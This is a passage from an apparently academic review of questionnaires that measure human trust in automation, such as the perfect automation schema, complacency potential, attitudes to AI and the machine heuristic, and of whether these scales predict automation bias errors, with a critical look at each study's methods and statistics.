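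Lin and colleagues' data allow a partial test of this explanation. The 118 participants, all from a university's psychology student pool, played a soldier travelling along a convoy route with a robot partner. At each of 24 scenes in a simulated town, they stopped and the robot sent a text message classing the scene as safe or threatening. Participants then rated their confidence in the assessment and their willingness to act on the robot's recommendation.

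Participants received no feedback on whether the robot was right, but they could see when its assessment didn't fit the scene. For example, one of the eight most dangerous-looking scenes came with a message that the area was safe. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged about 4 when the message matched what people saw and about 2.5 when it did not.

Participants had completed the schema questionnaire before the task, along with a scale of their intentions to rely on a robot partner. After the task, they completed another trust questionnaire about this particular robot. The correlations were:

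| Outcome | High expectations | All-or-none thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to rely on a robot partner, before the task | .24 | −.02 |
| Trust in the robot's assessments and advice, during the task | −.07 | −.27 |
| Trust in the robot overall, after the task | −.04 | −.09 |

With 118 people, a correlation is statistically significant if it is at least about .18 in either direction. The correlation for high expectations was significant only before the task, and the one for all-or-none thinking only during it. For both subscales, the change from the first row to the second is also unlikely to be due to chance (p is about .007 for high expectations and .03 for all-or-none thinking, using a standard test for two correlations from the same people). So the same students showed something like both of the conflicting patterns, depending on whether they were rating robots they had not yet worked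 with or one they were watching.

The fit is imperfect, though. If high expectations raised people's initial trust and had no effect on how far it fell, people with high expectations should still have trusted the robot more during the task, but they didn't. Perhaps their trust fell further than other people's, as Dzindolet and colleagues would have predicted, although Huber and colleagues did not find this. Or a general intention to rely on robots may only weakly predict initial trust in a particular one. Nobody rated this robot before its first assessment, so the data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

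The effect of all-or-none thinking was also modest. A correlation of −.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation in trust, and it shrank to −.09 when participants rated the same robot on a different questionnaire. Lin and colleagues had told half the participants that the robot used physical evidence, such as chemical traces, and the other half that it inferred people's emotions and intentions. The correlation was −.41 in the first group and −.14 in the second. People may find it more natural to regard a sensor as either working or broken than to think that way about a judgement of someone's mood, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. (The text of the paper attributes the significant result in the first group to high expectations. According to its table, it belongs to all-or-none thinking.)

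Unreliable measurement could account for part of the conflict as well, if it weakened the correlations more in some samples than in others.

### The 2023 scale

Gibson and colleagues set out to fix this problem. In their first study, they wrote new items for both parts of the schema and selected the final set using exploratory factor analysis, a method that finds which items people tend to answer alike. In a second study, they confirmed that the items still formed the same two groups and compared the new questionnaire with other measures. Its reliability was acceptable in both studies.

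They also found that the old and new scales were about equally good at predicting how trustworthy people considered a system, how far people intended to rely on it and whether they endorsed its use.

The more reliable scale predicted no better than the old one, but higher reliability was unlikely to improve prediction much. According to the formula given earlier for how unreliable measurement lowers correlations, raising a scale's reliability from .60 to .80 would lift an observed correlation of .25 only to about .29. A study would need a very large sample to detect that difference, so the result doesn't rule out that the new items are better. It does suggest that poor reliability was not the main reason for the old scale's modest correlations with trust.

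Gibson and colleagues describe the second part of the schema slightly differently, as low forgiveness after a system fails. All-or-none thinking is a belief about how machines work, whereas low forgiveness is a way of reacting to them, and someone can be unforgiving without thinking that a system is either perfect or useless. If a questionnaire asks people how they would react to a failure, and the experimenter then asks how they feel after one, a strong correlation between the answers may show only that people can predict their own reactions, so measuring behaviour would be a more demanding test.

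The 2023 scale is probably the better choice for a new study because it is more reliable. The older scale has more published results to compare with. Neither has an established record of predicting errors.

### The evidence on behaviour

Most research on both scales uses only self-reports. Huber and colleagues and Lin and colleagues measured reported trust. Gibson and colleagues asked people whether they intended to rely on a system but did not measure whether they did. Only one published experiment appears to have compared schema scores with records of whether people followed an aid and whether they checked it, and it reported no relationship.

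Hidalgo, Schuler and Yang (2024) reported that experiment in *Individual Characteristics and Operator Dependence Behaviors in Human-Automation Interaction*. Like Skitka's flights, it had two competing tasks. The 52 university students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target. They also had to report any human figure in a set of four photographs, which they could see only by switching away from the joystick task. An imperfect aid announced "danger" or "safe" for each set. Participants completed the seven-item version of the 2015 scale before they used the aid.

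Hidalgo and colleagues scored three kinds of behaviour that matter here:

- Blind compliance is reporting a threat after an alarm without looking at the photographs.
- Blind reliance is reporting nothing when the aid raises no alarm, again without looking.
- Cross-checking is switching to the photographs to see for oneself.

Unlike a simple error count, these measures show whether people looked before they followed the aid.

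Hidalgo and colleagues report no significant correlations for either part of the schema. They found no personal characteristic related to compliance, but blind reliance was related to a tendency to take risks and to several decision-making styles.

This is weak evidence against the schema. With 52 people, a study has about a 58% chance of detecting a true correlation of .30 and about a 29% chance of detecting one of .20. Hidalgo and colleagues also removed outliers, which would reduce those chances a little. The positive findings also need caution, because the study measured 28 characteristics and defined five behaviours. If the researchers tested all 140 combinations, about seven correlations should have been significant by chance, and they report four.

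Showing participants their performance after every trial may also have hidden an effect. If believers trusted the aid at first but distrusted it later, the two stages would have cancelled out in the average over all trials, as in the second row of the earlier table.

Even a clear result would not have shown directly whether the schema predicts errors. The compliance score covers correct alarms as well as false ones, so a participant could score high but make few commission errors if the alarms were usually right. Similarly, blind reliance leads to an omission error only when the aid fails to signal a real threat. To connect the schema with automation bias, researchers would have to report compliance and reliance separately for the trials on which the aid was wrong.

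Lin and colleagues also found that, in the group whose robot inferred emotions and intentions, neither schema subscale was significantly related to how threatening people judged the scenes to be. This is only weak evidence that schema scores don't affect people's own judgements of danger, because the analysis did not separate scenes where the robot's message was misleading, and the group had only 59 members.

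### Blame after an error

*Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026) links the schema to a different outcome, how people assign responsibility. In the study, 48 participants read scenarios in which a human analyst worked with an AI system, and divided responsibility between the two before and after learning of an error. Those with stronger beliefs in perfect automation held the analyst less responsible and the AI more responsible both times. Participants who considered themselves expert in AI also held the AI more responsible, but only after learning of the error.

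It is a little surprising that people who think AI is nearly perfect would blame it, rather than the human, when something goes wrong. Blaming the AI makes more sense if they see it as really doing the work, or if they judge it by a higher standard.

Gonzalez and colleagues present this as an extension of automation bias theory, but their participants had no advice to follow and nothing to monitor, so assigning blame in the story was not an automation bias error. Blame and automation bias may still be linked. The 2001 army report lists the spreading of responsibility between person and machine as one of three proposed reasons why people misuse automation, and someone who regards the AI as responsible for the outcome may feel less need to check its work. Testing this would require measuring blame and checking in the same people, and the scenario study measured only blame.

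### A test that could detect the effect

A fair test of the schema would measure both subscales before participants first saw the aid. It would give no feedback during the first half, reveal one clear failure to everyone at the midpoint, and include the same number of wrong recommendations in each half. It would also need to measure participants' baseline performance without the aid, for the reasons given in the previous section.

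If the schema works as its proponents think, high expectations should predict more commission errors in the first half, and all-or-none thinking should predict fewer in the second. All-or-none thinking should also predict that people reject more correct advice after the failure, because someone who has decided the aid is useless has no reason to reject only its mistakes. With enough participants, finding no relationship in either half would be good evidence against the schema as a predictor of automation bias. The halves need to be analysed separately because the two effects could cancel out in the total.

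## Propensity to trust technology, complacency potential and attitudes to AI

Other questionnaires measure a general readiness to trust machines, a tendency to monitor them too little, or a favourable attitude to AI, all of which are broader than a belief in perfect machines. People who scored high on one of the attitude scales accepted more of an AI's wrong answers in a separate task a week later, a link that neither schema scale has been shown to have. High scorers also rejected fewer of the AI's correct answers, so the result does not show that low scorers are better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

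The evidence for the trust and complacency scales is thinner, and much of it consists of correlations with other self-reports.

### Sample items

People rate how much they agree with statements like those in the table below. The items on trust and complacency come from *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a 2019 paper by Stephanie Merritt and colleagues. The last item comes from ATTARI-12, a general questionnaire on attitudes to AI. The full questionnaire is on Chemnitz University of Technology's *ATTARI* page.

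| Item | Scale | What agreement expresses |
|---|---|---|
| "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" | Propensity to trust machines (2011) | Readiness to trust |
| "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller" | Complacency-Potential Rating Scale (1993) | Preference for a machine over a person |
| "Automation should be used to ease people's workload" | 2019 complacency scale, workload part | Approval of using machines |
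| "It's not usually necessary to pay much attention to automation when it is running" | 2019 complacency scale, monitoring part | Low need to check |
| "AI will make this world a better place" | ATTARI-12 (2024) | General approval of AI |

Only the item about the cash machine compares a machine with a person.

### Propensity to trust

Merritt's propensity to trust machines scale has six items, including reversed ones such as "For the most part, I distrust machines". In the 2019 paper, 475 online workers completed it along with several related questionnaires. The six items formed a single factor, meaning that one underlying trait could account for the pattern of answers, and their reliability was acceptable. In the same sample, neither part of the 2015 perfect automation schema scale was reliable enough, and the correlation between the two parts was .60, compared with .05 and .38 in the two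 original samples.

A newer scale, the PTT-A, measures propensity to trust automated technology. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) developed it in an online study with 669 participants, then confirmed its structure in a second sample. The paper also established retest reliability, meaning that people get similar scores when they answer again later. This matters for a scale meant to measure a stable trait, and Cronbach's alpha can't show it.

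The PTT-A is based on the idea that trust in machines is a specific form of trust in general. People start with some readiness to trust others, and experience with technology then adjusts that readiness for machines. In the paper, trust in machines was more strongly related to technology-related outcomes than trust in people was, and it predicted them better than basic personality traits alone.

If a specific trait predicts better than a general one, more specific wording might help too. The Propensity to Trust in Technology scale asks about "technology", which could mean a kettle or an autopilot, so two people who give the same answer may have different machines in mind. In an experiment with 55 people, researchers replaced "technology" with "automated agent". Participants completed both versions and the 1993 complacency scale, then played an investment game in which their bets measured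 their trust in a robot partner. Only the reworded scale predicted both the bets and how trustworthy people considered the robot. It was also more reliable than the original version.

The idea is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. With 55 people, a correlation must reach about .27 to be statistically significant. If the reworded scale correlated .30 with the bets and the original .20, only the first correlation would be significant, yet a difference that small could easily arise by chance. Betting on a robot is also not an automation bias error, because the person has not overlooked any evidence that the robot is wrong.

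Specific wording also has a drawback. The more closely the items describe one system, the more they measure trust in that system rather than what people believed before using it. For an experiment with a chatbot, items about "AI assistants" would probably be a good compromise.

### Complacency potential

Singh and colleagues published the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale in 1993. They started with 100 items about attitudes to automation and kept 16. In a sample of 139 people, the items formed four factors, named confidence, reliance, trust and safety, with alphas from .82 to .95. Many later researchers have ignored the four factors and added all the items into one total.

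Merritt and colleagues could obtain only the 12 items printed in the original paper, and in the 2019 sample neither four factors nor one fitted the answers well. The comparative fit index was .71 with four factors and .76 with one, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least .90. Three of the four subscales also had alphas well below desirable levels.

The original sample may have been too small. In a simulation study that Merritt and colleagues cite, analyses with five people per item found the correct factors only 40% of the time, and those with ten people per item 60%. Some of the items are also outdated, since they refer to video recorders and library card catalogues.

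A more basic problem is that, despite its name, the scale mostly measures trust in particular technologies rather than poor monitoring. A pilot can agree that automatic landing systems have made flying safer and still watch every instrument during landing.

Merritt and colleagues therefore wrote ten new items about using and monitoring automation, many of them set in situations where people are busy. They used half of their sample to find the factors and the other half to confirm them. The items split into a workload part (alpha = .87) and a monitoring part (alpha = .79). The fit index was .92. The two parts correlated at only .21, even after correcting for unreliability, so they recommend treating them as separate scales.

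The workload part resembles the older measures, correlating .54 with the 1993 scale and .56 with propensity to trust machines. The monitoring part correlated only .05 with the 1993 scale and overlapped far less with propensity than the workload part did. How much people like to use automation apparently has little to do with whether they think it needs watching.

To test the new scale, Merritt and colleagues asked the same participants to imagine being very busy and to say how often they would monitor various systems, such as a self-driving car. The monitoring part predicted these answers with a coefficient of −0.42, or −0.38 after controlling for all the other scales. The workload part did not predict them, and the 1993 scale's prediction fell just short of significance.

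The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this result. Its results section says that high scorers were less complacent, but its discussion says that they were less inclined to monitor. Higher outcome scores meant more monitoring, so the discussion must be right if high scorers were those who agreed with items like the one in the table.

The result is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because people who have just agreed that automation needs little attention will naturally say they would give it little. Merritt and colleagues recommended testing the scale against eye movements or the time people take to notice that an aid has failed.

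The monitoring subscale still seems the most promising of these measures for a study of omission errors, because people make such errors when they fail to monitor the system. But it does not measure belief in machine superiority, since someone might monitor too little either because they think machines are excellent or because they find monitoring dull.

The 2019 data weakly suggest that belief matters. When Merritt and colleagues entered all the older scales together, only high expectations significantly predicted intended monitoring, with a coefficient of −0.27. Propensity to trust had a coefficient of −0.12 and was not quite significant. So people who thought automation performs very well intended to monitor it less than people who were equally ready to trust machines but had lower expectations.

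Merritt and colleagues report that several studies, most using the 1993 scale, found correlations between complacency potential and behavioural outcomes such as task performance and error detection. Because the scale mixes trust, reliance and comparisons with humans, it is hard to know which of these produced the correlations.

### Trusting machines and thinking they are better

Trust is a willingness to depend on something, whereas belief in machine superiority is a judgement about whether a machine is more accurate than a person. A driver may follow a navigation app every day without thinking it chooses better routes than a local taxi driver. A patient may believe software reads scans more accurately than doctors and still want a doctor to decide.

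Trust also depends on more than accuracy. The 2024 PTT-A paper draws on three models of trust in people. One covers beliefs about others' competence, goodwill and integrity. Another leaves out competence and includes how it feels to trust someone. A third adds attitudes to risk and sensitivity to betrayal. If trust in machines works similarly, two people who think a machine is equally accurate could trust it to different degrees because one dislikes taking risks.

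In *Trust in AI Revisited*, a survey of 97 employees at a large Swiss bank, propensity to trust helped to explain the employees' trust in AI, but their ratings of the AI's performance did not significantly predict it. Such ratings had predicted trust in an earlier study of students. The difference may be due to chance, because the bank sample was small.

Belief in machine superiority and propensity to trust are hard to separate in practice, because people who think machines are more accurate have a good reason to trust them. Merritt and colleagues tested a model in which propensity to trust was a broad trait underlying all the other scales. The 1993 scale, the workload part and high expectations were all fairly strongly related to that trait. The model fitted slightly worse (fit index .81) than one that kept the scales separate (.84). The scales therefore overlap a lot but are not interchangeable.

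Unreliable measurement makes the overlap look smaller than it is. If two scales each have a reliability of .80, an observed correlation of .54 corresponds to a true correlation of about .68. If trust correlates .30 with errors, and belief in superiority correlates .68 with trust but has no influence of its own, belief would still correlate about .20 with errors. An experimenter who measured only belief would wrongly conclude that it influenced errors.

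The obvious remedy is to measure both and enter them in the same analysis. An experimenter can also ask parallel questions about machines and people, then subtract one score from the other. This removes general trustingness, but the difference is less reliable than either score:

reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the two scores − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

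The formula assumes that both scores vary by about the same amount. If each has a reliability of .85 and they correlate at .50, the difference between them has a reliability of .70. Writing the comparison into each item, as in the statement about the cash machine, avoids the subtraction.

### When a machine and a person disagree

Belief in machine superiority should matter most when a machine and a person give conflicting advice. For *In Automation We Trust?* (2016), Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn asked 126 undergraduates to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. An automated map of past bomb sites and insurgent activity favoured one route, and an intelligence officer in a video recommended another.

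Participants completed a ten-item scale of dispositional trust before the task and rated their trust in the map and the officer afterwards. A one standard deviation increase in dispositional trust was associated with increases of .33 standard deviations in trust in the map and .50 in trust in the officer. This is unsurprising, given that one of the items was "I believe in human goodness". People who score higher on the scale trust people and things in general a little more, so they have no particular reason to side with the machine.

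Pearson and colleagues did not analyse which route people chose, so the study provides no evidence about behaviour. They suggested that future research measure trust and reliance together. A useful test of belief in machine superiority would measure how often people side with the machine on trials where the human is right.

The study also found that participants who experienced a higher workload trusted the map less, so any extra errors people make under pressure need not come from greater trust.

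### How strongly trust predicts dependence

If propensity affects errors through trust in a particular system, the strength of the link between trust and behaviour limits how well any propensity scale can predict errors. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on people using chatbots to search for information, cites two studies in which trust predicted reliance and, as a result, over-reliance. But Patton and Wickens's review, which covered many more studies, found a low average correlation between trust and dependence across people.

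A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, could give a more precise estimate of the link between trust and behaviour. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) is a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, not of that link. It describes a field with many overlapping constructs and questionnaires whose validation varies widely. Any pooled estimate of the link to behaviour would therefore mix studies that measured different things under the name of trust.

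A low correlation could also hide a strong effect at one end of the scale. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the relationship between trust and reliance is not linear. Perhaps most people check an aid about equally often, and only those with very high trust stop checking. A correlation across everyone would then understate the risk of error in that small group, so error rates are worth plotting at each level of trust.

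A rough calculation suggests that propensity scales may predict errors only weakly. It assumes that propensity correlates .33 with trust in a particular system, in line with the convoy study, and that this trust correlates .30 with accepting wrong advice. If propensity affects errors only through trust, the two correlations multiply to give about .10. An experimenter would need about 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. With 55 people, the chance is about 11%.

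### Attitudes to AI and missed errors

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had a large enough sample in *Bias in the Loop*, where they asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The journal version, published in April 2026, reports the same main findings as the 2025 preprint.

The study began with a survey of attitudes to AI and automation. Of the 3,187 people who completed it, 1,230 returned a week later for what looked like an unrelated task. Beck and colleagues then recruited others who had not taken the survey. Because the survey came first, the study avoids the timing problem in the work of Skitka and of Shaw and Nave.

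The survey used a six-item scale of attitudes to AI. *Measuring public opinion towards artificial intelligence* (Novotny, Weber and colleagues, 2025) tested this scale on 1,001 people in Germany and 3,091 in the United States. The items formed a single factor and predicted whether people accepted several uses of AI. According to a summary by the company OwnYourAI, the scale has an alpha of .95 and its items cover feelings, behaviour and beliefs.

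Novotny and colleagues built on existing questionnaires, apparently including ATTARI-12, which covers the same three areas. Besides the item in the table, ATTARI-12's positive statements include "I look forward to future AI developments" and "I would rather choose a technology with AI than one without it". None of its 12 items is a claim that AI is more accurate than people. High scorers like AI and want to use it, which may or may not be because they think it performs better.

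Each participant saw ten tables of emissions data. A value above each table gave the emissions of a particular type in a particular year, "according to the AI", and participants marked it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually chosen all the values, and they based the errors on ones that language models had made in earlier work.

The first three values were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Beck and colleagues scored only the remaining seven, of which four were wrong and three correct. They also varied whether participants had to type in the correct value after rejecting one, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus.

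People with more favourable attitudes to AI accepted more of the wrong values and were less accurate overall. Both relationships remained after Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent on the task and the experimental conditions. Accepting a wrong value is a commission error, and there is little evidence of this kind for the trust and complacency scales. Sceptics wrongly flagged more of the correct values.

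The preprint charts the size of these effects but gives no numbers for them in its text. Their statistical significance does not mean they are large, because a study of 1,230 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as .08.

None of the other factors that Beck and colleagues varied consistently made people more accurate. Participants who had to type in a corrected value made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values. Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three values made a meaningful difference. People may have judged each value on its own, held views about AI that three examples could not change, or not noticed that the early values were wrong.

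### The comparison with demographics

Beck and colleagues describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics, which also mattered. Men were more accurate than women, and people aged 35 and over missed fewer errors than younger people. Black participants missed more errors than Asian American participants, the comparison group.

The ranking depends partly on how the researchers grouped people. They split attitude scores into quarters, and on a normally distributed scale the average person in the top quarter is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average person in the bottom quarter. If the odds of accepting a wrong value doubled between those two groups, the odds ratio per standard deviation would be only about 1.3. Sex has no extreme groups to compare. A fairer ranking would be based on how much each characteristic improves the prediction of errors when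 added to the rest.

The 1,554 people who did not take the survey performed like respondents with favourable attitudes to AI. This is puzzling because, if the respondents were typical, the others should have performed about as well as the average respondent. The people who skipped the survey were recruited later and may have liked AI more, since only the survey sample was designed to match the US adult population. The survey may also have made sceptics a little more watchful, although Beck and colleagues added a week's delay to prevent this.

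### Whether sceptics detect errors better or reject more

Sceptics in this study rejected more of the wrong values and more of the correct ones, which is consistent with a shift in c, the general willingness to accept advice. Their higher accuracy may not mean that they judged the values better, because four of the seven values were wrong, which favoured anyone inclined to reject. Rejecting all seven without looking would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for accepting them all.

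The table below uses invented figures for two people who are equally good at telling correct values from wrong ones:

| | Favours AI | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values accepted | 80% | 68% |
| Wrong values accepted | 50% | 35% |
| d′ | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy when four of seven values are wrong | 63% | 66% |
| Accuracy when one of ten values is wrong | 77% | 68% |

In Beck's task, this sceptic would be more accurate. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the sceptic would be much less accurate, although neither person's judgement has changed. The sceptic is more accurate only when more than 44% of the values are wrong.

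Sceptics may still have been somewhat better at spotting errors. Beck and colleagues report a significant relationship in their regression between attitudes and missed errors, but mention none between attitudes and correct values wrongly flagged as errors. If the sceptics' extra rejections fell mainly on wrong values, they were telling wrong values from correct ones, not just rejecting more. But each person judged only three correct values, too few for a reliable score. One of the three was apparently a figure for the phone company BlackBerry that only 21% of people marked correctly, because recognising it as right required specialist knowledge of emissions accounting.

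Some errors were also much harder to catch than others. Participants caught 82% of mistyped or invented digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or type of emissions, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules about which figures count. People who missed these may not have understood the rules, in which case trust in AI would explain little about why they missed them.

Beck and colleagues had no unaided group and did not control for education or task skill, so the sceptics may simply have been better at reading tables.

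Other attitude scales cannot yet help settle the matter. In *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, for example, Schepman and Rodway (2026) tested a ten-item scale against how comfortable people felt with seven kinds of AI application.

Beck's existing data could answer part of the question. Reporting d′ and c for each quarter of the attitude scale would show whether sceptics discriminate better on average. Averages across hundreds of people are much more precise than individual scores based on seven values. A new study could add a block of tables without AI suggestions and make most of the AI's values correct, as they would be with a good tool.

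If sceptics detect errors better, they are the right people to check almost any AI's work. If they only reject more of its output, the choice depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its errors are. For the two people in the table, if missing an error is five times as bad as wrongly flagging a correct value, the sceptic is the better checker when more than about 14% of the AI's values are wrong.

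## The machine heuristic scale

The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate, objective or secure than people. Of the beliefs researchers have measured, it is the closest to belief in machine superiority, and it has had a validated scale since 2024. Studies using various questionnaires have linked it to people's willingness to give a machine their card details and to their trust in news supposedly written by AI. No study seems to have tested whether it also predicts who accepts a machine's wrong advice.

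### A belief that needs a cue

S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, introduced the machine heuristic in 2008 as part of a theory about how people judge online information. According to the summary in *AI Agency in Fact-Checking* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), features of an interface remind people of beliefs they already hold. For example, the label "written by AI" may remind a reader of the belief that machines are objective, so the reader assumes the article is objective without examining it.

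The belief should therefore affect a judgement when something signals a machine source and make no difference when the source appears to be human. Statisticians call this an interaction:

judgement = baseline + b × belief + m × cue + i × belief × cue

The cue is coded 1 for a machine source and 0 for a human one. The effect of belief is b when the source is human and b + i when it is a machine. Under the machine heuristic, b should be close to zero and i positive. If high scorers instead trust both sources more, b should be positive and i close to zero.

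An experiment in which all the advice comes from an AI measures only the total, b + i. An employer can use that total to predict which staff will follow a faulty AI tool, but it doesn't show that they follow it because of a belief about machines rather than general trust.

### Card details and a chat agent

Sundar and Jinyoung Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, tested the interaction on 160 people. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, online workers used a human or machine chat agent to find and buy a plane ticket. The agent then asked for their credit card details, and participants reported whether they intended to give them. Five statements measured how strongly they believed in the heuristic.

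Stronger believers in the machine heuristic were more willing than weaker believers to give their details to the machine, but the two groups did not differ when the agent was human.

This is a good model for testing a belief as a trait because the comparison with a human agent rules out some other explanations. People who worry little about fraud, or who tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, should also be more willing to give their details to a human.

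Anyone copying the design should test the interaction directly, because with 80 people per agent, a significant correlation of .30 would not differ reliably from a non-significant one of .10 (p is about .19).

Sundar and Kim list automation bias among their paper's keywords, but disclosing card details is not an automation bias error, because the agent gave no wrong advice and participants had no contrary evidence to overlook. Giving card details is also a normal step in buying a ticket, so participants had no correct answer to miss.

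The belief was also different. Sundar suggests that people trust machines with private information because machines don't gossip or try to exploit it. Someone could believe this and still doubt a computer's medical advice.

### How the 2024 scale was built

Several studies have measured the heuristic with just a few items each, and the items cover different things. Oh and Park (2022), in *Are you aware of what you are watching?*, compared machines directly with people. Wischnewski and Krämer (2022), in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, asked only about machines, in terms close to the high expectations part of the perfect automation schema. Lan and colleagues asked about the source participants had just seen.

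| Study | Sample item | Compares machines with people? | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Park | "Machines are more objective than human when performing a task" | Yes | .56 |
| Wischnewski and Krämer | "if a machine does a job, then the work was error-free" | No | .80 |
| Lan and colleagues | The fact-checker "has machine-like precision" | No | .83 |

The only questionnaire in the table that includes the comparison is also the least reliable. Its three items cover objectivity, ethics and harm to others, and a person could easily agree with one and reject the other two.

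Yang and Sundar (2024) set out to define the concept and build a proper scale in a paper also called *Machine heuristic*. They first gave 270 people an open-ended survey and wrote items based on the answers and their own definition. They then ran an exploratory factor analysis on answers from 448 people and a confirmatory one on answers from another 411.

The result was a scale of seven items, along with six sets of labels that describe machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. The seven items reflect how strongly a person holds the heuristic, so people who hold it more strongly should tend to agree more with all of them. Yang and Sundar treat the labels as formative indicators, meaning components that together make up the concept. Income and education, for example, are formative indicators of social status, since each contributes to status even if the two don't rise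 together. The labels don't have to correlate with one another either, so Cronbach's alpha is the wrong test for them.

"Rigid" and "superfluous" make it harder to read the labels as a measure of belief in superiority. Calling a machine rigid could be praise for applying the same rule to everyone, or criticism for mishandling exceptions. Someone who considers machines superfluous has little reason to defer to them. The table below shows invented ratings, from 1 to 7, of how well each label fits machines:

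| Label | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 7 | 4 |
| Efficient | 7 | 5 |
| Fair | 6 | 3 |
| Complex | 4 | 5 |
| Rigid | 2 | 6 |
| Superfluous | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 27 | 27 |

Person A thinks far more highly of machines, but the totals are the same. An experimenter should use the seven items as the belief score and analyse each label separately. Of the six labels, "expert" seems the most likely to predict commission errors, because calling a machine an expert comes closest to saying that its answer is right.

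### Positive and negative heuristics

In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) distinguish a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, from a negative one, the belief that machines can't make nuanced subjective judgements. Someone can hold both, and which one comes to mind may depend on the task. For example, a person might trust software to add up invoices but not to recognise sarcasm.

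Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence* describes the experiment, in which researchers told 676 Americans that they were helping to test a system for moderating social media. Each participant saw a post that had or had not been flagged as hate speech or suicidal ideation, and learned whether an AI, a human or both had made the decision. Participants then answered a questionnaire about their own characteristics.

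People who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive about machines. "Power users", who have a lot of experience with information technology, were more likely to apply the negative heuristic and trusted AI moderators less. Conservatives were more likely to trust AI moderation. Fear of AI also helped predict which heuristic people applied.

The finding about distrust creates a problem for any scale that compares machines with people, because a person can score high by thinking well of machines or badly of people. Suppose one person rates machines' accuracy at 6 out of 7 and people's at 4, while another rates them at 4 and 2. Both rate machines two points higher, but the second person doesn't think machines are especially accurate and may be less inclined to follow one.

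A user who sees wrong advice has to choose between the machine and their own judgement, and many people who think machines outperform the average person may make an exception for themselves. Most of the students in Dzindolet's soldier experiments bet on their own answers even after learning that the aid was much more accurate. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of medical studies, found that experts and people with more self-confidence were less susceptible to incorrect AI advice. A study of the machine heuristic should therefore also ask participants how well they expect to do on the task themselves.

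Positive and negative heuristics can also cancel each other out. Lan and colleagues showed 506 Beijing residents news articles promoting conspiracy theories, with labels naming an AI or a human as the author and as the fact-checker. On a seven-point scale, labelling the author as an AI raised the articles' credibility by .18 points through the positive heuristic and lowered it by .21 through the negative one. The label had no significant effect overall.

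*When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 291 Americans who saw headlines checked by an AI or by people. Both heuristics predicted trust. In Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, Liao explains that the opposing views offset each other, which may be why studies that compare only average trust get inconsistent results.

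Lan's scores measure how machine-like one source seemed to people who had just seen its label. They help explain how a label works, but they can't identify in advance who will make errors. To do that, participants must respond to general statements about machines before they see the aid.

In *Development and validation of the Attitudes Toward Algorithms Scale*, Bock and Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2025) introduced a scale that partly overlaps with the machine heuristic scale. They developed their scale in three studies and found that laypeople's attitudes depend on how objective, ethical and effective they believe algorithmic decision-making is. They also found that these attitudes are ambivalent, which fits the idea of separate positive and negative heuristics.

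This scale is broader than the machine heuristic because it includes beliefs that have little to do with accuracy, such as the belief that algorithms are ethical. The part about performance is probably the most relevant to a study of automation bias. The scale also covers algorithmic decision-making in general, from entertainment to criminal justice, whereas a decision aid leaves the final choice to a person.

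### Ratings of news and videos

Three studies come closer to automation bias because participants evaluated material from a machine or human source. All three measured opinions of the material or its source, and their results conflict on how belief in machine superiority affects those opinions.

Wischnewski and Krämer found the predicted interaction. The 394 people in their analysis read a short article about gender-neutral language in German, supposedly written by a journalist or by a news algorithm, and rated how accurate, authentic and believable it was. According to the reported coefficients, each extra point of belief in machine superiority on a seven-point scale went with .32 points more trust in the article when it was attributed to the algorithm and .10 points more when it was attributed to the journalist.

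But participants answered the belief questions after reading. Liking the supposedly AI-written article might have raised their opinion of machines, while liking the journalist's article would not have. That would produce the same interaction even if prior belief had no influence, so a study that includes a human source still needs to measure belief first.

The paper also reports that people trusted the human author more once the analysis included belief. But the coefficient behind this claim describes someone with a belief score of zero, and the scale starts at 1. At the average score of 3.79, the human author's advantage in trust was only about .12 points, and above a score of about 4.3, people trusted the AI more. Researchers can avoid this mistake by subtracting the average from everyone's belief score before running the analysis.

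Oh and Park found the opposite effect of belief. They showed 89 South Koreans the same list of 14 recommended videos and attributed it to either an expert editor or an AI. Half of the videos were inappropriate, containing material such as hate speech or instructions for 3D-printing a gun. On average, participants liked the recommendations better when they were attributed to the AI. But among participants told that the AI had chosen the videos, those who believed more strongly in machines had worse attitudes to the recommendations (a standardised coefficient of −.27). Belief made no significant difference among those told that the editor had chosen them.

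Oh and Park suggest that believers expected the AI to know their tastes and were disappointed because everyone got the same list. This resembles the reversal that the perfect automation schema predicts after a failure. The result could also be a fluke, because each group had only about 45 people and the belief measure had low reliability (alpha = .56).

They interpret the more positive attitudes to the AI's list as automation bias, but those attitudes don't show whether participants failed to notice what was wrong with the list. Participants had two minutes to watch whichever videos they chose, so counting how many inappropriate ones each person opened would have come closer to an error score.

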